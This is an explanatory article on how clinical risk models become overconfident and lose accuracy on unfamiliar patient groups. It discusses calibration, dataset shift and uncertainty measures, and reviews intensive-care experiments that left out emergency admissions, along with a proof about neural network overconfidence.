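# Overconfident clinical prediction models and the slow detection of their decline in new patient populations

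## Risk scores, confidence and unfamiliar patients

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that turns a patient's data into a probability or score for an outcome such as death in hospital or sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. British general practitioners use one called QRISK3 to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease before discussing statins. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that researchers publish thousands of new models each year, most of them unfit for clinical use because of small samples, poor methods or too little testing on new data.

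Developers fit a clinical prediction model to the records of past patients, and a hospital then uses it on new ones. When a new patient is of a kind that was rare or absent in those records, even a well-built model still produces a risk score, often close to 0% or 100%, with no sign that the score is a guess. The hospital may not discover that these scores are unreliable until it has treated many such patients and knows their outcomes.

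### From a record to an alert

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data*, Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020) built a model to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of an intensive care stay. Their data came from MIMIC-III, a research database from a Boston hospital, and covered 21,139 stays with a mortality of about 13%. For each stay they took 17 clinical variables, such as heart rate and blood pressure, and used seven stretches of each variable's measurements: the whole series, and its first and last 10%, 25% and 50%. They computed six statistics for every stretch, including the minimum, the mean and the number of measurements. This gave the model 17 × 7 × 6 = 714 features, or predictors, per stay.

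Training means choosing a rule that links the features to the outcome. In logistic regression, the commonest method in medicine, the rule is a weighted sum squeezed into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k)}}$$

Here the *x*'s are the features, the *b*'s are the weights and *p* is the risk. The computer searches for the weights that minimize the average error over the past patients. A neural network replaces the weighted sum with a longer chain of calculations, but it is also trained to minimize the average error. Developers then test the model on patients they kept out of the training.

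Risk scores rely on the assumption that future patients come from the same population as past ones, which Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) call crucial in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*. The usual test, in which developers split one hospital's records at random, cannot check this assumption. Both halves contain the same mix of patients, so a good result on the second half is no evidence about anyone outside that mix.

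To act on predicted probabilities, a hospital sets a threshold, such as 30%, and the software sends an alert for every patient at or above it. A lower threshold catches more of the patients who will deteriorate but also produces more false alarms. Where to set it depends on the consequences of missed cases and false alarms, which is a separate question from whether the probabilities are accurate.

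### Ranking and calibration

Researchers usually measure a model's quality by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who does not. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk will have the outcome.

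A model can do well on the AUROC and badly on calibration. Take ten invented patients, two of whom die, and two models.

| Patient | Outcome | Risk from model A | Risk from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | died | 60% | 90% |
| 2 | survived | 40% | 80% |
| 3 | died | 30% | 70% |
| 4 | survived | 20% | 60% |
| 5 | survived | 15% | 50% |
| 6 | survived | 10% | 40% |
| 7 | survived | 10% | 40% |
| 8 | survived | 5% | 20% |
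| 9 | survived | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | survived | 5% | 20% |

Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives 2 × 8 = 16 pairs. In 15 of them, the patient who died has the higher risk. In the other, patient 3, who died, ranks below patient 2, who survived. Both models put the patients in the same order, so both have an AUROC of 15/16, or 0.94. Model A's risks add up to 2.0 expected deaths, which matches the two that occurred, but model B's add up to 4.9. With a threshold of 30%, model A produces three alerts and model B produces seven, and the extra four are all for survivors. Underestimating risk is more dangerous. If model A's risks were halved, its AUROC would still be 0.94, but patient 3's risk would drop to 15% and the patient would die without an alert.

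*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a test of two cardiovascular models on two million British patients. The NICE Framingham model ranked patients marginally better than QRISK2, with an AUROC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated their risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Calibration can also worsen as medicine improves. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. At the start of a British and Irish dataset in 2001, its average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, while actual mortality had fallen to 2.8%. Performance drift is this sort of change over time in how well a deployed model predicts.

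Ten patients are far too few to judge calibration outside a made-up example. Van Calster and colleagues report a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. If 13% of patients die, a hospital would need about 1,500 patients to observe 200 deaths.

### A risk of 50% and an unknown risk

Suppose a model gives two patients a 50% risk of death. The model's data include a thousand past patients with records nearly identical to the first patient's, of whom 500 died. Nobody can tell whether this patient will die, but the 50% risk is well supported. The data include nobody similar to the second patient, so the model is extrapolating, and the true risk for patients like this one could be 5% or 90%.

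The prediction for the first patient has aleatoric uncertainty, which arises because patients with the same recorded data have different outcomes. Training on more patients of the same kind will not reduce it, though adding a new laboratory test might. The prediction for the second patient also has epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little relevant training data and shrinks as more is added. A doctor cannot tell from a single risk figure which situation applies.

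An interval around a predicted risk can help show how uncertain it is. Riley and colleagues describe a hypothetical 54-year-old with a head injury, whose risk of death or severe disability within six months is 0.59 according to the CRASH tool, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 0.69. Every value in that interval is a high risk. They also built a model of death after a heart attack from only 500 patients, 35 of whom died. One person's predicted risk was 0.24, with an interval from about 0.08 to 0.58, which is too wide to be much use in making decisions. They calculated that interval by bootstrapping. They drew patients at random from the original data, with repeats allowed, fitted the model again, and did this 10,000 times to see how much the person's predicted risk varied.

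Most models come without an interval, and then people tend to read confidence off the risk itself. A common measure is entropy:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy of a predicted risk, a measure of its uncertainty, is highest, at 1 bit, when the risk is 50%, and falls to 0 as the risk nears 0% or 100%. At a risk of 2% it is about 0.14 bits, so a patient with that risk counts as a near-certain case whether the model's training data included ten thousand similar patients or none. Meijerink and colleagues point out that ordinary classifiers often give unjustifiably high confidence for cases far from their training data. A model is overconfident in this sense when its estimated uncertainty is lower than its errors justify.

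Intervals are only a partial remedy. Riley and colleagues note that they tend to widen for patients with rare combinations of features, but warn that they may be unreliable if the data do not represent the patients on whom the hospital will use the model. Bootstrapping resamples patients from the database, so if the database contains no trauma patients, none of the 10,000 resamples will either. The refitted models may then all give similar but wrong predictions for a trauma patient. Some definitions of epistemic uncertainty cover only what bootstrapping measures, the chance variation in who entered the sample. *Quantifying generalization error in machine learning prediction of cognitive decline* uses a broader definition that includes limited coverage of the range of possible patients, which matters most for a new kind of patient.

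### Three kinds of dataset shift

An out-of-distribution (OOD) patient comes from a population that differs from the one the model was trained on. Dataset shift is the wider term for any difference between the training data and the data the model is used on. Such a shift is a change in P(*X*, *Y*), the joint distribution of the features *X* and the outcome *Y*. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) divide these changes into three kinds in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*.

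**Covariate shift** is a change in patients' features, P(*X*), while the risk for any given set of features, P(*Y*|*X*), stays the same. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an urban hospital whose inpatients may change in this way after it takes over rural practices.

**Label shift**, or prior probability shift, is a change in how common the outcome is, P(*Y*), while patients with the outcome and patients without it each look the same as before. Guan and colleagues imagine a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, moved to one where 20% do. The model will underestimate risk at the second hospital, and Bayes' rule gives the correction. The odds of sepsis rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, so each patient's predicted odds must be multiplied by 2.25. A predicted risk of 30% becomes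 about 49%. The AUROC does not change, because the correction keeps patients in the same order.

**Concept shift** is a change in the relation between features and outcome. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a patchy, hazy pattern on chest X-rays that might have indicated bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 afterwards. The pandemic also changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, so a Michigan hospital switched off its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020. Reweighting for prevalence does not fix this, because the model has learned a relation that no longer holds.

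In practice the three occur together. A merger that brings in rural patients can also bring in more sepsis and different habits of ordering tests.

Finlayson and colleagues use "dataset shift" more narrowly, for cases in which the mismatch makes a model underperform. The neutral sense is more useful for monitoring, because a shift does not always harm performance. Dockès and colleagues simulated a disease in which the new patients were older than those in the training data. A flexible model learned the relation between features and disease well enough to work on the older patients, but a model restricted to a straight dividing line did not. Age did affect performance when they predicted smoking status in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Models trained on younger participants performed worse on older ones than models trained on older participants. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement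 to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* cites a large drop in the performance of a model of rheumatoid arthritis outcomes, whose AUROC fell from 0.91 at a university hospital to 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital, which serves poorer patients.

Developers can give more weight to patients in the training data who resemble the new ones, but only if there are any. As Dockès and colleagues put it, no weighting scheme can turn a dataset of men into one with both sexes. A model's risk estimate for a wholly new kind of patient is an extrapolation, which may be right or wrong.

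### From a new group to a discovered fault

The harmful case runs through a sequence of events:

1. A new group of patients arrives.
2. The model does worse on them.
3. Its confidence does not fall.
4. Clinicians act on its output.
5. The outcomes arrive later.
6. Someone compares them with the predictions.

At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, a model estimated the risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) tracked how many flagged patients staff had to screen to find one true case. In the first year the monthly median was 19. In February 2021 the hospital extended the model to a much broader population, and the median rose to 136, although it was 22 within the original group. Because the hospital had made the change, it could see the effect by separating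 the two groups. The increase doesn't prove that the model had become less accurate for anyone, since the number to screen also rises when the outcome is rarer.

A model's errors on a new group of patients are harder to detect when the hospital doesn't know the group has arrived. Suppose a model predicts an average risk of death of 10% for 950 familiar patients and for 50 new ones. The prediction is correct for the familiar patients, but 30% of the new ones die. Overall mortality is then 11% instead of the predicted 10%, a difference the hospital would probably attribute to chance. To find the error, someone would have to think of comparing predicted and actual mortality within the new group.

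Label delay, the time between a prediction and its outcome being known and recorded, also makes decline hard to detect. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) predicted death within two weeks in Toronto hospitals. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, they regard waiting for measured performance to fall as impractical because of this delay. Treatment complicates the comparison of predictions with outcomes. If an alert leads to prompt care and the patient lives, the record shows a high risk and no death, which looks just like a false alarm. Davis and colleagues observe that clinicians may notice trouble before it shows up in any of these statistics.

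A hospital can try to prevent harm by having the model abstain, which means withholding a prediction for a patient and leaving the case to clinicians or another procedure. This works only if the hospital has a way to detect that the patient is unfamiliar. The hospital can also run the model in silent mode, on live patients but with its output hidden from clinicians, so that staff can compare predictions with outcomes before clinicians use the model. This can reveal poor predictions for groups who appear during the trial, but not for those who arrive afterwards.

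Researchers can simulate the first three events with old records. They can train a model without one kind of patient, such as emergency admissions, and then check whether its uncertainty is higher for those patients.

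## The emergency admissions experiment in intensive care data

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained models to predict death in hospital using two large sets of intensive care records. They left one group of patients out of the training at a time and checked whether the models' uncertainty was higher for those patients than for familiar ones. For most groups it was not. Emergency admissions were the most worrying case because the models ranked these patients' risks much less accurately than usual, and the models' uncertainty barely separated them from familiar patients.

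Ulmer and colleagues inferred that a hospital in this position would have to treat several unfamiliar patients before it noticed the decline, and that wrong predictions could do harm in that time. Their data were retrospective, so the patients' outcomes were already on record when the experiment began, and nobody used the predictions to treat a patient.

### Two databases and one task

MIMIC-III, the Boston database, holds 61,532 intensive care stays by 46,476 patients. Ulmer and colleagues kept adults who stayed at least 48 hours. They dropped stays with no data from the first 48 hours, and those with several intensive care transfers in one hospital admission. This left the 21,139 stays described earlier, from 18,094 patients, and mortality was 13.23%. Their other database, eICU, covers patients from many American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The same criteria left 38,072 stays, one per patient,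 and mortality was 12.53%.

Ulmer and colleagues predicted death from the first 48 hours of data. They built features the same way as for the earlier MIMIC-III model, but used only the 14 clinical variables present in both databases, which gave 588 features instead of 714. They trained the models on 70% of the stays, tuned them on 15% and tested them on the remaining 15%.

They compared eight models that predict death. Three of them produce a single risk for each patient: logistic regression, an ordinary neural network, and the same network with its outputs rescaled to improve calibration. The other five produce several risks for the same patient, so that disagreement between them can serve as a sign of uncertainty:

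- Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times and switches off a random selection of its units each time.
- Bayes-by-Backprop learns a range of plausible values for each weight and draws a new set of weights for each prediction.
- A plain ensemble consists of several networks trained separately.
- A bootstrapped ensemble trains each network on a different sample of the patients.
- An anchored ensemble ties each network's weights to a different random starting point, which keeps the networks from becoming too similar.

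They also trained two models that score only how unusual a patient's features are. Probabilistic principal component analysis fits a simple distribution to the training data and computes how improbable a new patient is under it. An autoencoder compresses a patient's features into a few numbers and reconstructs the originals from them, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the patient is unlike those in the training data.

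### Leaving a group out

Ulmer and colleagues removed every emergency or urgent stay from the training data, leaving only elective (planned) admissions. They then computed the model's uncertainty for the emergency patients and for a test set of elective patients.

They summarized the comparison with a detection AUROC, the probability that a random left-out patient has a higher uncertainty than a random familiar patient. It does not depend on which patients died. At 1, the uncertainty separates the two groups perfectly. At 0.5 it does no better than chance, and below 0.5 it tends to be lower for the left-out patients than for the familiar ones.

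They repeated the experiment for men, women, white patients, black patients, elective admissions and four groups of diagnoses, including acute kidney failure and epilepsy. In MIMIC-III they also tested newborns. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues, 2021) later described two ways to form such groups. Researchers can withhold some patients from the training data, as with the emergency admissions, or use patients whom a study's entry criteria exclude. Newborns belong to the second type because the main cohort included only adults.

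To check whether the groups differed from the remaining patients, Ulmer and colleagues ran a statistical test on each feature. In MIMIC-III, 59% of the features differed significantly for emergency admissions, 70% for newborns and about 30% each for men and women. These percentages are a weak guide to how unusual a group is, because with thousands of patients even a tiny difference in average heart rate can be statistically significant.

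### Four measures of uncertainty

Suppose *K* models, or *K* runs of one model, give a patient the risks *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, with mean *p̄*. Ulmer and colleagues used four measures.

**Maximum probability** is the probability of the more likely outcome, the larger of *p̄* and 1 − *p̄*. A low value means high uncertainty. The maximum probability is 98% when the risk is 2%, and 70% when the risk is 30%.

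**Predictive entropy** is *H*(*p̄*), the entropy of the mean risk, by the formula given earlier.

**Standard deviation across models** measures how far the individual risks lie from their mean:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-\bar p)^2}$$

**Mutual information** is the entropy of the mean risk minus the mean entropy of the individual risks:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k)$$

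It is zero when all the models agree and grows as they diverge, so researchers use it to isolate epistemic uncertainty.

These formulas differ from those in the appendix to *Trust Issues*, which contains two mistakes. It describes entropy as low when the probability is spread evenly over the outcomes, which is when entropy is highest. It also omits the square from the formula for the standard deviation. Without the square, the deviations above and below the mean cancel and the answer is always zero, so the published results cannot have come from the printed formula. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2021) gives a correct formula for the variance but makes the same mistake about entropy.

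Three invented patients show how the measures behave.

| Patient | Risks from five models | Mean risk | Predictive entropy | Standard deviation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30%, 30%, 30%, 30%, 30% | 30% | 0.88 bits | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% | 30% | 0.88 bits | 14 points | 0.07 bits |
| C | 1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 3% | 2% | 0.14 bits | 0.9 points | 0.003 bits |

Patients A and B have the same entropy, even though the models agree about A and disagree widely about B, because entropy depends only on the mean risk. Maximum probability also depends only on the mean risk, and with two possible outcomes the two measures always rank patients' uncertainty in the same order.

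This matters when an unfamiliar group has a low predicted risk. For example, a hospital might take a model trained on very sick patients, many with risks around 30%, and start using it on a healthier group with predicted risks around 2%. Predictions for the new patients would have an entropy of 0.14 bits, compared with 0.88 bits for the familiar ones. The detection AUROC would be far below 0.5, because entropy depends on how sick the patients appear to be.

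Measures of disagreement avoid only part of this problem. For patient C, the highest of the five risks is three times the lowest, yet the standard deviation is under one percentage point. Toure and Stephens (2026) point out in *Not Just How Much, But Where* that the variance of a predicted probability cannot exceed *p̄*(1 − *p̄*), where *p̄* is the mean risk. The standard deviation can therefore reach 46 percentage points when the mean risk is 30%, but only 14 when it is 2%.

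### Rescaled features, left-out groups and another database

To imitate faulty data, Ulmer and colleagues picked a feature at random and multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient. They repeated this with 100 features for each multiplier. For most of the models, uncertainty fell as the values became more extreme, when it should have risen, and the AUROC for detecting the altered data dropped well below 0.5. The autoencoder, the principal component model, the anchored ensemble and Bayes-by-Backprop did better. Ulmer and Cinà later proved that, under certain conditions, the uncertainty of a common type of neural network settles at a fixed level as a feature grows without limit.

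Bayes-by-Backprop's success is weak evidence for using it. Its AUROC for predicting death was only 0.63 on MIMIC-III, and Ulmer and colleagues suspect that it detected unusual inputs mainly because it had fitted the data poorly. Earlier, *Bayesian Modelling in Practice* (2019) reported that the uncertainty of a network of the same kind increased significantly on out-of-domain patients in MIMIC, and concluded that the network could identify such patients effectively. That network used fewer features, which may have made it easier to train. A doctor also needs a warning about the individual patient, and uncertainty can be significantly higher for out-of-domain patients as a group even when their individual scores overlap a great deal with those of in-domain patients.

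When whole patient groups were left out of training, every model failed to separate those unfamiliar patients from familiar ones, except when the group was newborns. The autoencoder and the principal component model did less badly but still failed, which suggests that many of these groups are mixed in among the other patients. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023) later benchmarked detectors on medical records to see which work better.

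Newborns are an easy test for overconfidence. A heart rate and blood pressure that are normal in a newborn would be alarming in an adult, so a model trained on adults will probably not give newborns the very low risks that would be taken as certainty. Researchers still use this test. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), for example, tests its methods on 5,357 newborn records from MIMIC-III after training on 40,406 other stays. Success on newborns is weak evidence of how a model will perform on emergency admissions, who are adults with the same kinds of measurements as everyone else in the cohort.

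Finally, Ulmer and colleagues treated each database as the unfamiliar population for models trained on the other. The two databases were almost completely separate when plotted together, and the autoencoder and principal component model detected the change best. Some of the other models did fairly well from MIMIC-III to eICU, but not in the other direction. The models still predicted death well, so a population can evidently be easy to tell apart from the training data without its deaths being hard to predict. The ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.87 on the other database in both directions, slightly better than on its own.

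### How strong the emergency result is

Emergency admissions, by contrast, were hard to detect, and the models predicted their deaths poorly. The table gives each model's AUROC for predicting death in MIMIC-III.

| Model | All patients, normal training | Emergency patients, left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Neural network | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Network with rescaled outputs | 0.85 | 0.74 |
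| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Plain ensemble | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Anchored ensemble | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Bayes-by-Backprop | 0.63 | 0.43 |

In their discussion, Ulmer and colleagues give a range of 0.71 to 0.74 for emergency patients and describe detection of this group as barely as good as random guessing.

The two columns cover different patients, and emergency patients may be harder to rank even for a fully trained model, but this can't be the main reason for the drop. A table in the earlier paper by Meijerink and colleagues, who used the same cohort, lists 18,299 emergency stays with a mortality of 14.8% and 2,840 elective stays with a mortality of 3.4%. Emergency patients therefore made up about 97% of the deaths and 85% of the survivors. The overall AUROC is calculated from pairs of one death and one survivor, and in about 82% of these pairs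 both were emergency patients. Even if a normally trained network had ranked all the other pairs perfectly, it would have needed an AUROC of about 0.81 among emergency patients to reach 0.85 overall. Leaving emergency patients out of the training therefore lowered the AUROC among them by at least 0.07.

It is less clear why leaving out emergency stays hurt performance so much. They made up 86.57% of the training set. Without them, about 2,000 elective stays remained, with fewer than 70 deaths, and the models used 588 features. A model trained on so few deaths would probably do badly on almost any patients. Ulmer and colleagues report no comparison with a model trained on an equally small random sample of all stays, which would separate the effect of unfamiliar patients from the effect of a tiny training set. In eICU, where the emergency group was under 3% of the training set, leaving it out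 did little harm. The network with rescaled outputs still had an AUROC of 0.82 on those patients, compared with 0.84 overall.

The distinction matters little to whether uncertainty gives a warning, because in both cases the models have too little relevant data and their uncertainty should have been high. It does matter when applying the result to a real hospital. A model trained on tens of thousands of stays and then used on a small new group of patients is in a different position from one trained on 2,000 stays and used on a group six times as large.

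The AUROC also doesn't measure calibration, and poor calibration may be the more dangerous error. A model trained on patients with a mortality of 3.4% may predict risks that are far too low for patients with a mortality of 14.8%. If the difference were pure label shift, the predicted odds of death would be too low by a factor of about five. The actual error would probably be smaller, because the emergency patients' measurements would show that some of them were sicker. Neither paper reports calibration for this group.

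Ulmer and colleagues say that noticing the decline would take considerable time, but they did not simulate a hospital checking its model or estimate how many patients such a check would need. The inference is still reasonable, because if the model's uncertainty doesn't rise, the hospital has to find the decline in the outcomes of patients it has already treated. The example is somewhat artificial, since hospitals record whether an admission is an emergency, and a simple rule could block predictions for emergency patients without any measure of uncertainty. These patients are better understood as a stand-in for changes that no field in the record identifies.

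### The earlier result on the same stays

Ulmer and colleagues published their results in December 2020. Seven months earlier, Meijerink and colleagues had run the same leave-a-group-out test on the same 21,139 stays and got a different result for emergency admissions. The papers share two authors, Meijerink and Cinà, and all the authors worked at Pacmed, a company in Amsterdam.

Meijerink and colleagues tested an ensemble of five neural networks, an ensemble of five logistic regressions and Monte Carlo dropout, measuring uncertainty by predictive entropy. These methods detected emergency admissions more easily than any other left-out group. The models ranked emergency patients relatively poorly, but their predictions for these patients were also less certain. They ranked elective patients very well, with more certain predictions than for familiar patients. The other groups had detection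 AUROCs close to 0.5.

The papers broadly agree on elective admissions. Ulmer and colleagues single out elective patients as a group that the predictive models failed spectacularly to detect. This is to be expected with entropy, because elective patients have a mortality of 3.4%, so a model trained on emergency patients will give most of them low risks, which have low entropy. The papers also agree about corrupted data. When Meijerink and colleagues multiplied a random feature by a large number, their ensembles became more certain. The researchers point out that this can be sensible in a way, because a model that links temperature to death will reasonably predict a very high risk for a body temperature of 100 °C, even though that temperature is impossible.

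The disagreement about emergency admissions remains, and the choice of measure cannot explain it, since both papers used entropy. The most important difference between the set-ups is probably class weighting, which Ulmer and colleagues don't mention. Because few patients die, Meijerink and colleagues multiplied the training error on each death by the number of survivors per death, so that deaths and survivals counted equally in total.

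Class weighting changes the predicted risks and therefore their entropy. Elective stays have about 28 survivors for each death, so an ideal model trained on them with this weighting would predict odds of death about 28 times the true odds for every patient.

| True risk | Entropy without weighting | Predicted risk with weighting | Entropy with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.14 bits | 36% | 0.95 bits |
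| 10% | 0.47 bits | 76% | 0.80 bits |
| 30% | 0.88 bits | 92% | 0.39 bits |

The weighting reverses the order of the three patients, so the most uncertain is the one with a 2% risk rather than the one with a 30% risk. Meijerink and colleagues saw a related effect in their test data. When they excluded the most uncertain patients, the AUROC for predicting death rose with weighting but fell without it, because the patients excluded without weighting included many of those who died.

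So "higher entropy" may refer to different patients in the two papers, which could account for the disagreement but not its direction. Emergency patients are sicker, and in the table weighting makes predictions for sicker patients look more certain, whereas Meijerink and colleagues found predictions for emergency patients *less* certain. Their result would make sense if most emergency patients received predictions corresponding to a true risk near 3.4%, where the weighted entropy peaks, while most elective patients received much lower ones. Neither paper reports the predicted risks needed to check this. It is also odd that emergency patients were so hard to detect without weighting, because higher predicted risks should then have meant higher entropy. Perhaps models trained on fewer than 70 deaths gave low risks to almost everyone.

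Other differences could have contributed. Meijerink and colleagues used 17 clinical variables, compared with 14 for Ulmer and colleagues. Their networks had two layers of 100 units, while the best network Ulmer and colleagues found for MIMIC-III had one layer of 30, a size they reused for their ensembles. With so few deaths in the training data, how each team happened to divide the stays may also have mattered. Both teams made their code public, so it should be possible to run Ulmer and colleagues' models with and without class weighting and see whether the difference disappears.

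### Confidence where the predictions are good

Meijerink and colleagues drew a more reassuring conclusion from their results. In their view, a model's overconfidence about an unfamiliar group arguably does not matter if it predicts well for that group. They think it matters more that uncertainty rises for groups on which the model predicts badly, as it generally did in their experiment.

A system that raised an alarm for every patient from a different hospital would have raised tens of thousands of alarms when Ulmer and colleagues moved their models between databases, even though the predictions were fine. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between a classifier's uncertainty about which label to assign and whether the input comes from a new population. On this view, a low detection AUROC for elective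 admissions is not necessarily a failure, because the uncertainty measure was never suited to recognizing new populations.

Still, the argument depends on uncertainty rising reliably when performance falls, and emergency admissions in the later experiment are a counterexample. Their predictions of death were the second worst among the groups in MIMIC-III, yet the models did not detect them. The models did detect newborns, who had the worst predictions, with AUROCs between 0.34 and 0.52. Most of the other groups had mortality AUROCs of about 0.8 or higher, a range too narrow to provide much evidence either way.

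Meijerink and colleagues also judged performance on each left-out group by the AUROC, which does not measure calibration. The model they tested on elective patients was trained on emergency patients, who died more than four times as often. It could have ranked the elective patients almost perfectly by risk while greatly overestimating that risk, and class weighting would have pushed the estimates even higher. In a hospital that sends alerts at a fixed risk threshold, such overestimates would cause many false alarms.

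The hospital would also need outcomes for the new group to tell whether the model's rankings were good, because uncertainty alone would not show this. Low uncertainty about elective patients accompanied good rankings in Meijerink and colleagues' experiment, but unremarkable uncertainty about emergency patients accompanied poor ones in Ulmer and colleagues' experiment.

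## Why neural networks stay confident on unfamiliar patients, and which detectors do better

The networks in the 2020 experiments became more certain as a measurement grew implausibly large, and they did not separate most left-out patient groups from familiar ones. A year later, Ulmer and Cinà explained the growing certainty with a mathematical proof, and researchers have since found detectors that mostly avoid it. The proof does not explain why networks miss unfamiliar patients whose measurements look ordinary, and newer detectors are barely better at identifying them.

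### The proof

The proof concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. An invented network with one feature and two such units is enough to show the argument. Let *x* be a patient's result on a blood test, standardized so that the average is 0 and most patients fall between −2 and 2. The network computes a score:

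$$s(x) = -2 + \max(0,\,x) - 1.5\,\max(0,\,x-2)$$

It then turns the score into a risk with the sigmoid, the same squeezing function as in logistic regression.

| Blood test | Units switched on | Score | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | None | −2 | 12% |
| 0 to 2 | One | −2 + *x* | Rises from 12% to 50% |
| Above 2 | Both | −0.5(*x* − 2) | Falls from 50% towards 0% |

Between the points where a unit switches on or off, the score is a straight line. A real network has hundreds of features and many more units, but it works the same way. Each combination of switched-on units corresponds to a region in the space of possible patients, and inside a region the score is a plain weighted sum of the features. The argument then runs as follows:

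1. The number of regions is finite, so some of them must extend without limit.
2. Take a patient and increase one feature while the others stay the same. The patient moves along a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line can't leave one and come back to it, so the patient must eventually enter a region and stay there.
3. Inside that last region, the score changes by the same amount for every unit of distance. Unless that amount is zero, the score heads for plus or minus infinity.
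4. The sigmoid flattens out at both ends. The risk therefore approaches 100% or 0% and stops changing.

In the invented network, the last region begins at *x* = 2, and the score there falls by 0.5 per unit of distance.

| Distance beyond *x* = 2 | Score | Risk | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 bit |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 0.84 bits |
| 10 | −5 | 0.7% | 0.06 bits |
| 20 | −10 | 0.005% | 0.0007 bits |

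If no patient in the training data had a result above 3, training fitted the slope of −0.5 to the few patients between 2 and 3, and the risk of 0.005% comes from extending that line far beyond them. Measured by entropy, this is the most certain prediction in the table, although it has the least evidence behind it. Logistic regression has the same weakness because it is equivalent to a network with a single region.

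### Conditions, and what happens to ensembles

Ulmer and Cinà move one feature at a time, and credit Hein and colleagues with a 2019 proof for the case in which all the features grow together. Ulmer and Cinà's general version gives the network a separate output for each class, here death and survival, and requires every output to have a nonzero slope for every feature in the last region. For the risk to reach 0% or 100%, the outputs must also have different slopes for the feature that moves. If the two outputs change at the same rate, the gap between them stays the same, and so does the risk.

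These conditions usually hold. In a two-feature example, only about 6.3% of the points that Ulmer and Cinà plotted had a zero slope. Even where the slope is zero, the warning doesn't return. In the invented network, both units are off when the blood test is below 0, so the risk stays at 12% however low the result falls.

The theorem also covers several networks used together if each one meets the condition. As the feature grows, maximum probability, variance, entropy and mutual information all settle at fixed levels. These levels can still indicate high uncertainty, for example when five networks have all reached their last regions and the risk goes to 0% in some and 100% in others.

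| Networks whose risk goes to 100% | Mean risk | Entropy | Standard deviation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of 5 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 5 | 20% | 0.72 bits | 40 points | 0.72 bits |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 0.97 bits | 49 points | 0.97 bits |

If all five networks' slopes have the same sign, every measure indicates complete certainty, but if two have the opposite sign, the uncertainty is close to its maximum and would be a good warning that the input is unfamiliar. Ulmer and Cinà's conclusion that these methods can't reliably detect unfamiliar inputs therefore depends both on the theorem and on the slopes having the same sign, which is likely when the networks have all learned the same trend from the same patients at the edge of the data. In their plots, an anchored ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ, had fewer large areas of uniform certainty. That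 fits its better results with rescaled features in 2020.

The theorem has limited relevance to hospital patients. It describes what happens as a feature grows without limit, and gives no information about a patient at a particular distance from the training data. Emergency admissions are adults whose heart rates and blood pressures mostly fall within the range of elective patients, so the theorem can't explain why the models were confident about them. It also doesn't apply to categories such as sex or hospital ward, which cannot grow. Ulmer and Cinà don't settle whether it extends to networks with GELUs, a smooth activation function similar to the ReLU.

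### Detectors that measure unfamiliarity directly

If a network's predicted risk is a poor guide to whether a patient is unfamiliar, one alternative is to compare the patient's data with the training data. *Unmasking the Chameleons*, a 2023 benchmark by Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà, tested 24 detectors that give each patient a novelty score. Seven were density-based detectors, which learn how common different combinations of features are and ignore the outcome. The other 17 were post-hoc detectors, which work on top of an already trained prediction model. Some of these, such as maximum probability, use the model's predicted probabilities. Others measure how far the network's internal values for a patient are from its values for the training patients.

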